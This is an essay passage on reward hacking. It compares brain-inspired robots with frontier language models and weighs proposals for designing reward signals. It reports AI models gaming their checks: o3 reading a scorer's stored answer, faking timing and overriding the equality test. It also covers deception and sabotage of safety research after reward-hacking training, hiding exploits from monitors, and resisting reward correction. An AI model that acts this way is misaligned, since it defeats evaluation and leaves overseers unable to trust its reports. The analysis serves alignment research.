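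The goblin case involved both a faulty judge and a change in the data. The change in the data resembles the robot's clusters, because in both cases what the system did earlier determined what it learned from later. OpenAI does not report retraining a model without the recycled answers, so it is hard to say how much of the spread those answers caused.

### Reward hacking in frontier models

A scrap of reflective paper could have satisfied Darwin X's platform detector, but there is no report of anyone trying it. Frontier models, the most capable of their time, have provided many real cases. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the evaluation organisation METR, describes several. In one, OpenAI's o3 had to write a fast program whose output a scorer would compare with a correct answer. The model's code searched the computer's memory for the answer the scorer had already calculated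 and returned it. The code also disabled part of the timing, so the program appeared to finish almost instantly.

METR detected reward hacking in 0.7% of o3's runs on one large collection of tasks. It was more than 43 times as common on a second collection, where o3 could see the whole scoring function, and o3 eventually did it in every run of one task. METR asked o3 ten times whether the plan described above followed the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" each time.

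METR also changed the instructions for one task, ran each version 20 times, and counted how often o3's first response contained a plan to reward hack.

| Addition to the instructions | Runs with such a plan |
|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Use only methods the designer likely intended | 95% |
| Do not cheat | 80% |
| Do not reward hack | 70% |
| The work will help Alzheimer's research, so take no shortcuts | 70% |

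With 20 runs per version, the difference between 80% and 95% is only three runs, so the instruction to use intended methods may not have made things worse. But none of the additions helped much.

Newer models still do this. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a review for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, collects results from several groups. The table combines some of these results with METR's figure for o3.

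| System | What the researchers counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| o3 (METR, 2025) | Runs with reward hacking on a large set of tasks | 0.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026) | Attempts with reward hacking on an early version of a coding test | About 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 Max (Cursor, 2026) | Successful solutions that retrieved a known answer | 63% |
| Coding agents in real use (Transluce, 2026) | Transcripts with severe cheating, such as lying about success | Nearly 2% |

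These rates do not form a trend, because they have different denominators and some tasks made cheating much easier than others. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns against combining such figures and cites a fairer comparison within one family of models. On the same set of tasks, DeepSeek-V3 used exploits in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero, a version with additional reinforcement learning, in 13.9%. This suggests that reinforcement learning can increase reward hacking, but the comparison covers only one pair of models. Rogero finds mixed evidence on whether more capable models hack rewards more often.

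Models now cheat often enough to interfere with measurements of what they can do. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and found more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. METR also estimated the length of task that Sol can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. The estimate was 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success.

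The outcome resembles that of the Sussex agent, and the mechanism is partly the same, since selection and reinforcement learning both favour whatever raises the score. But the Sussex agent could not examine its estimator, whereas o3 found the answer by working out how the scorer operated.

METR also points out that models receive no reward during its tests. Their cheating is evidence of what they learned earlier, when similar behaviour presumably did earn reward. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) supports this explanation. It tested frontier coding models on difficult problems in an environment secured against cheating. Nearly every model still tried to obtain the answer instead of working it out, for example by searching the project's history for the official fix. The attempts were most common on the hardest problems. The paper interprets them as a shortcut learned in training environments that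 leaked answers. If so, the models' behaviour resembles Darwin X's search for a platform that was no longer there.

Learning to cheat can also affect behaviour unrelated to the original task. Rogero summarises a November 2025 Anthropic study that found that learning to reward hack drastically increased deception, interference with monitoring and sabotage of safety research. Training on human feedback then removed this behaviour from casual conversations, but not from more complex tasks. None of the robot experiments found anything comparable. Darwin V's mistakes could spread from one cue to an earlier one, but the robot had no general idea of cheating that could spread to unrelated tasks.

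### Limits of the comparison

Language models start with a great deal of knowledge about what people want, because they first learn from human writing. Darwin VII had no information about its designers' intentions, so its failures could only come from its wiring and experience. o3's answers show that a model can identify what the user intended and still do something else. This knowledge also permits a remedy called "inoculation prompting", in which developers tell a model during training that reward hacking is acceptable, so that it is following instructions when it cheats. Brain-based robots received no instructions that could change the meaning of a value signal in this way. Rogero reports that inoculation prompting reduced the wider misbehaviour in Anthropic's study, although the method has known gaps and the reasons it works are poorly understood.

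Modern agents can also plan, which Darwin X apparently could not. A language model can read a scoring program and invent an exploit it has never used before. Rogero describes an extreme case from July 2026, when OpenAI models attacked the AI company Hugging Face and several other victims, apparently to cheat on their assigned tests.

A model may represent the process that trains it. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), researchers gave models contrasting beliefs about what a grader rewards and what people want, and observed which they acted on. According to Rogero, o3 increasingly favoured what the grader rewards as its training progressed. Two other models became more sensitive to beliefs about the grader after training that taught them to reward hack.

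Of the evidence here, this comes closest to the devaluation test that the robots were never given, because the models changed their behaviour after learning about a reward but before receiving it. Models that respond this way also pose a risk that the robots did not. If developers penalise every exploit they detect, a model may learn to hide its exploits, and METR warns that a fall in visible cheating would then be hard to interpret.

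Many current models train on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and code. Such a check is more like Darwin VII's sense of taste than like a reward model, because its result does not depend on the style of the response. This avoids some of the decline that Gao and colleagues measured. But unlike Darwin VII, which could not rewire its taste sensors, a model can sometimes alter the check. For example, o3 once replaced the operation that a scorer used to compare two answers, so that every comparison came out equal.

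The robots are easier to understand than today's agents because they are smaller. Darwin VII had about 20,000 simulated units and encountered two kinds of block, so its designers could have listed every cue that came with a good taste and tested each one separately. The CoinRun researchers could fix their agent because they knew that the coin and the wall always appeared together. OpenAI first noticed the goblins in November 2025 but did not find the cause until after GPT-5.5 had begun training.

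## Should AI designers copy the brain's innate signals?

The human brain is the best-known example of a large learning system that a few built-in signals steer fairly well. The Transmitter's *What AI can learn from hunger* (2026) presents it as a model for AI safety because a small set of wants durably controls a much larger cognitive system. Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, has worked on the idea for years. He thinks researchers should study the brain's innate signals closely, but he also thinks nobody yet knows how to write a version that would make a powerful AI care about people.

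### A learning part and a steering part

Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* summarises Byrnes's division of the brain into two interacting systems. The learning subsystem starts much like an untrained neural network and learns from the animal's experience. The steering subsystem is mostly hardwired and supplies the goals, priorities and reward signals that shape this learning. Byrnes places the reward function mainly in the hypothalamus and brainstem, and much of the learning in the cortex.

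The steering subsystem does a similar job to Edelman's value systems, but Byrnes describes it in reinforcement learning terms. Darwin VII's value signal sped up learning after both good and bad tastes, whereas Byrnes's innate drives mark pain as bad and eating when hungry as good. He also thinks brains use model-based learning, which Darwin X did not.

Byrnes (2025), in *We need a field of Reward Function Design*, complains that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning probably gives a few paragraphs to what the reward should be and the rest to maximising it. He finds the same imbalance in neuroscience. He worries most about "behaviorist" rewards, which depend only on an agent's visible behaviour and the state of the world. A penalty for lying, for example, applies only when somebody detects the lie, so in practice it penalises getting caught.

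Suppose an agent receives a reward of 0 for honesty, 1 for an undetected lie and −2 for a detected lie. If overseers detect half of its lies, its average reward per lie is −0.5. But if it lies only when the chance of detection is one in ten, the average is 0.7, so training would favour careful lying over honesty.

Byrnes concedes that neuroscientists disagree about whether the brain does reinforcement learning, and that much depends on how broadly they define it. His argument also concerns a kind of AI that does not exist yet. In December 2026, he still held in *My AGI safety research* that the cortex uses a different and more powerful learning algorithm than language models do.

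One of Byrnes's reasons is that people learn to drive with little instruction, while self-driving cars took experts many years to develop. A commenter on his 2025 post objected that human learners already have years of visual and motor experience, and that engineers designed the roads for them. This is a good objection because it explains much of the gap without assuming that people have a better learning algorithm or reward function. Another commenter thought Byrnes's questions also mattered for language models, since reinforcement learning is a growing part of their training.

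### How an innate circuit could attach to a thought

Human social motives are Byrnes's main example of a reward that does not depend only on behaviour. In *Reward Function Design* (2025), he describes someone who realises an hour later that a confusing remark was a compliment. The person feels pleasure because of a thought, without seeing or hearing anything new.

It is hard to see how genes could arrange this. An inherited circuit can respond to a spider in view, but it cannot directly detect that a person believes there is a spider behind the sofa. If only the sight of the spider felt bad, closing one's eyes would be a perfectly good remedy. Byrnes suggests that the brain extends its crude detectors to thoughts, and for thoughts about people the process would work like this:

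1. The brainstem has built-in detectors for human faces, voices and touch. They respond only when someone seems to be present.
2. While they respond, another circuit learns which activity elsewhere in the brain accompanies a person's presence. Some of this activity represents learned concepts of people.
3. When the detectors fall silent, this circuit stops learning but keeps working.
4. Thinking about an absent friend activates some of the same concepts, so the circuit responds to the thought.
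5. The response feeds into the reward function. Believing that the friend is suffering can now feel bad, however far away the friend is.

The pause in learning at the third step is essential. Suppose the circuit's response to the thought of a friend has reached 0.9. Without the pause, each thought of the friend when nobody is present would reduce the response by a fifth. After ten such thoughts it would be below 0.1, and the brain would in effect have learned that absent friends don't matter. With the pause, the response stays at 0.9.

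Darwin V's acquired value was one part of this arrangement. Darwin VII had a weak form of the pause, because its connections changed more slowly between important events. A robot whose value signal fell to zero between tastes would come closer to Byrnes's proposal, but nobody seems to have built one to test it.

Taken literally, the account has the circuit learn only when a person is present. A circuit that responded to everything would then fit its training data perfectly, so the circuit must also somehow learn from times when no one is present. Byrnes himself calls the account oversimplified.

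The pause would also preserve mistakes. Byrnes describes a trade-off in how far training should shape an agent's desires. Too much shaping leads the agent to exploit errors in the reward function, while too little leaves it with desires that depend on what it happened to learn early on and that it has to extend to new situations without correction. Darwin VII's aversion to blobs could have lasted for a similar reason.

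Copying human social drives would also copy their faults. Byrnes explains pride as the reward people get from imagining the approval of those they admire. One of his examples is someone whose friends like baggy jeans and who mocks a stranger for wearing skinny ones. He also refers to a single "compassion / spite circuit". In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he treats these drives as a possible starting point and says the code for good motives is still an unsolved problem.

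The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025) that an AI with alien motives could still follow instructions safely on the inputs that matter. This is an easier target because designers would not have to reproduce compassion. But developers would still have to train the AI to follow instructions, and if they rewarded only visible obedience, they would face Byrnes's problem with lying again.

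### Can genes point at a concept?

Alex Turner and Quintin Pope start from the same obstacle as Byrnes. They are the main developers of "shard theory", a 2022 account in which a person's values are many learned influences on decisions, each active in certain situations. Turner (2022), in *Human values & biases are inaccessible to the genome*, argues roughly as follows:

1. Genes can wire a circuit to the senses, because cells in the retina, for example, have predictable positions.
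2. A concept such as death forms through learning, probably in a part of the brain that starts out random. Its position and encoding therefore differ from person to person.
3. A circuit that genes fix in advance cannot find a concept whose position depends on later learning.
4. Genes therefore cannot wire a circuit that detects thoughts of death and makes them frightening.
5. People nevertheless come to fear death and care about their families. These values must form from simpler inherited signals, together with learning and experience.

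To support the second premise, Turner points to people blind from birth, whose brains develop very different functional areas. An inherited circuit that looked for the concept of a person in the usual place would miss it in a blind person, yet blind people also care about others. Turner first put the chance that genes access several such mental events at 4%, raised it to 8% after a discussion, and later lowered it to 3%.

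Turner also holds that reward shapes an agent's motives but isn't necessarily what the agent seeks. For example, a sweet taste strengthens whatever led a child to eat the sweet, and the child comes to want sweets rather than reward signals. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, he regrets the thousands of hours he spent proving theorems about power-seeking while influenced by the opposite idea, that reinforcement learning produces reward maximisers.

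The robots support the third premise and part of the conclusion. Different Darwin VII robots could use entirely different neurons to recognise the same object, so a designer could not have wired a value signal to "the striped-block neurons" beforehand. Acquired value solved this problem in Darwin V because experience strengthened the right connections, so the designer did not need to know in advance where the category would form.

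But a striped pattern is much simpler than the idea of death, and the robots' designers made learning easy by supplying feature detectors and pairing each pattern with a taste every time. With this pairing, Darwin VII could have come to value either the pattern or the tone that went with it. "Crude signals plus experience" explains how a learned concept can gain value, but not why most people come to value their friends rather than something that merely accompanies them, such as the sound of a doorbell.

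The evidence is mixed on whether learning agents seek reward. Darwin X could not represent its reward signal, so it could hardly have sought it, and the CoinRun agent ran past the coin that would have rewarded it. A language model can represent a grader, however, and some models have become more responsive to what graders reward as training progressed. Reward may not automatically be an agent's goal, but a capable agent may still be able to learn to make it one.

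In a strong reply to Turner, a commenter argued that the older parts of the brain regulate fear and hunger through signals about the state of the body, and that the newer parts learn partly by predicting those signals. Thinking about a dangerous-looking person with a weapon can therefore set off a bodily fear response without a gene for the concept of a weapon. Turner expected some of this to happen but asked for evidence that it gives genes meaningful access to abstract concepts. The reply describes much the same mechanism as Byrnes's. It gives more reason to doubt the word "inaccessible" than to doubt that experience has to connect the concept to the response.

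Another objection comes from *The heritability of human values* (2022), which criticises shard theory using behaviour genetics. Twin studies find that genes account for part of the variation in people's attitudes and personalities, which would be surprising if experience alone determined values. But genes could produce such variation by adjusting crude signals, without specifying any concept. Krichmar's robot became persistently anxious when he changed only how long its serotonin signal lasted.

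The remaining disagreement is largely about how much the innate part contains. A comment on *The heritability of human values* estimates that describing the brain's inherited reward circuits would take perhaps thousands of lines of simplified code, while describing everything an adult wants would take millions or billions. Even a few thousand lines is far more than the handful of connections that gave Darwin VII its innate preferences. Neither the robots nor the human case therefore shows that a designer can rely on a simple reward and rich experience alone.

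### Rewards taken from the world

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), the reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton would use many more signals. They argue that AI which learns mainly from human judgments cannot discover strategies that the judges fail to appreciate. They want agents to learn over months or years from "grounded" rewards, which come from the consequences of an action. For example, a report on a cake's taste from someone who ate it is a grounded reward, but an expert's approval of the recipe is not, because the expert is guessing how the cake will turn out.

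Heart rate, exam results, profit and carbon dioxide levels could serve as grounded signals. The user would state a goal, such as getting fitter, and a neural network would combine the relevant signals into a single reward. The agent would maximise this reward, while the system adjusted the network to increase the user's later satisfaction and reduce their discomfort. Silver and Sutton call this bi-level optimisation. They argue that it could correct a bad reward before much harm was done, but add that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment".

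Both men now have companies working on learning from experience. Silver's Ineffable Intelligence raised $1.1 billion in April 2026, as Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders’*. Sutton started Oak Lab in July to build an agent that keeps learning in real time, according to Constantin (2026) in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*.

Byrnes replied in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025) that every available signal is a proxy. A fitness agent could raise the step count by attaching the user's tracker to a paint shaker or by forcing the user to exercise. If happiness and distress affect the reward, the agent could force or manipulate people into giving signals that increase it. Byrnes argues that adjusting the combination of signals doesn't help if every available combination rewards something dangerous.

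Suppose an agent's reward is 1 point per 1,000 steps plus half a point per hour of sleep. A user who walks 8,000 steps and sleeps for 8 hours earns the agent 12 points. If a shaker records 72,000 false steps in place of the walk, the agent earns 76. The user complains, and the system cuts the weight on steps to a tenth. The real walk and sleep now earn 4.8 points, while the false steps and sleep earn 11.2, so cheating still earns more. A weight of zero would end the cheating, but the agent would then have no reason to encourage walking.

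Besides changing weights, Silver and Sutton's network could learn to recognise a tracker on a shaker or add a signal that is harder to fake. Byrnes admits that he is partly guessing at what they intend. An early mistake would probably be easy to notice and correct. His stronger argument is that an agent that plans well enough to expect the correction could hide its behaviour or prevent the user from changing its reward. Nobody has tested the proposal on such an agent.

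Until then, Byrnes expects the ordinary method to work well, where developers train an agent, watch it and fix the reward. In a comment on his post, he predicted that developers would correct o3's dishonesty very soon without new ideas. In its 2026 tests, METR found even more cheating in a newer OpenAI model, which suggests that he was too optimistic about this method. That makes it harder to trust a proposal that relies on repeated correction.

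Darwin VII's taste for conductive metal was also a grounded reward. Its meaning was fixed, which protected it from the drift seen in the Sussex experiment. But the robot could not tamper with the blocks or the experimenters, and its designers needed it to learn only one distinction. An agent with a broad goal and access to the outside world would not have these limits.

### What neuroscience could supply

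*NeuroAI for AI Safety*, a 2024 survey by Patrick Mineault and colleagues, reviews several ways neuroscience could help. Researchers could try to infer the brain's loss functions, which are the quantities that its learning reduces. They could also use brain recordings to adjust AI systems, build detailed simulations of brains and bodies, or adapt methods for studying neurons to artificial networks. Inferring the brain's loss functions bears most directly on Byrnes's problem. He also asks for maps of the brain's wiring to test his hypotheses about social drives.

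Such data would narrow the possibilities but might not identify the reward function. In the Sussex experiments, a neuron that tracked an agent's success turned out to help with steering. A copied reward function might also have different effects outside a human life. Children depend on other people for years and live among others of similar strength. An AI with the same innate drives but a different upbringing could learn different things, as Sporns and Alexander's robot did in different surroundings.

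Supporters of the enactive view of mind, including Di Paolo, have a more fundamental objection to copying a value system. They hold that events are good or bad for an organism because they help or threaten its survival as a system that continually maintains itself. On this view, value belongs to the whole organism in its surroundings, and a separate module can at most contribute to it. Copying the module into a machine that has nothing at stake would therefore not make anything good or bad for the machine.

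The enactive view may be right about what value is, but an engineer can use a signal that doesn't meet its definition. Darwin VII learned to sort its blocks although its survival did not depend on them. Following the enactive view fully would also create a safety problem, since a machine whose values came from its own survival would have a reason to resist being switched off. The objection is more useful as a warning that a signal's meaning can depend on the rest of the system, which anyone copying one part of the brain has to take seriously.

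### Is human evolution a success or a failure?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use human evolution as a warning in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants, but it produced people who want sweet food and sex. Once people had artificial sweeteners and contraception, they could satisfy these wants without the nutrition or the children. If AI training works the same way, a developer who rewards one thing may get an AI that pursues something quite different.

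Pope objected to an earlier version of this argument in 2022. Evolution selected genes, and the genes built reward circuits and learning rules, but each person's values formed within one lifetime. He thinks this lifetime of learning resembles AI training more closely than evolution does. On this view, a taste for ice cream is expected, because eating it activates the innate reward circuits.

People do not always pursue their innate rewards either. Byrnes gives the example of someone who refuses an addictive drug that would feel good because they don't want to become an addict. Some addicts take medicine that blocks the pleasure. Most people would call this wise, but to the reward function's designer, it would look like an agent altering its own reward to protect a learned goal.

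The verdict therefore depends on the standard, as the table shows.

| Standard | Success | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving descendants | Raising children | Using contraception to have none |
| Obtaining innate reward | Eating when hungry | Refusing a pleasurable drug |
| Caring about other people | Helping an absent friend | Cruelty to outsiders |

Evolution had no intentions, so none of these standards is what a designer wanted. People who call human values a success are usually applying the third standard, and they judge by the values evolution gave them. An AI developer has to choose the target first. Contraception is closer to the developer's situation, because the behaviour that selection had favoured no longer reliably led to the same result when conditions changed.

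The third standard still provides useful evidence. Byrnes estimates, without giving a source, that more than 95% of people have innate social drives. Most people do remain concerned about friends who cannot see or reward them, which is good evidence that a brain with fairly crude innate signals can learn such concern. It doesn't show which signals a programmer would need to include, or whether the concern would survive in an agent much more powerful than everyone around it.

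### Principles in plain language

Developers of language models can write the goal down, which neither evolution nor Edelman's group could do. Anthropic, for example, has a document of principles that it calls a constitution. In one form of training with such principles, a language model judges which of two answers better follows a principle, and developers use its judgments to train a reward model. Developers can also explain in words what was wrong with an answer instead of only lowering its score.

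This avoids the obstacle Turner described. A language model learns a concept of honesty from human writing before anyone rewards it for being honest. The developer can then use the word "honest" without knowing where or how the model stores the concept. Darwin VII did not understand words, so a designer who wanted it to prefer striped blocks had to pair stripes with a good taste.

Language can also correct a mistake without a painful or dangerous trial. *Experience Is More Than Reward*, a reply to Silver and Sutton, accepts that agents need to learn from real results but points out that people learn much of what they know from others through language. If Darwin VII had understood speech, the experimenters could have told it that blob blocks now tasted good, and it would not have had to grip one by mistake to find out.

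However, o3's response to instructions not to reward hack showed that naming a concept does not make a model act on it. The judge can also misread the principle, and it can penalise only the lies it detects. Training on written principles therefore still has the weakness that Byrnes finds in rewards for visible behaviour, even though the principle mentions honesty rather than not getting caught.

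Byrnes thinks today's language models are mostly well behaved because they imitate human writing, and he doubts this will last. *Foom & Doom 2* (2025) predicts that reward hacking will again be a serious problem in the next kind of AI, because programmers write reward functions in code, not natural language. But the distinction isn't that sharp, because the code can have a language model score the result against a written principle. Byrnes replies that putting another learning system inside the reward function changes the form of reward hacking but doesn't eliminate it.

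His reply is plausible for an agent that searches hard for flaws in its judge, as the experiments on learned reward models showed. It is less convincing as a reason to prefer brain-like signals, because a circuit that learns to recognise thoughts about people is also a learned judge. An agent could find thoughts that satisfy the circuit without helping anyone, and humans may already do this when they enjoy imagining how generous they would look.
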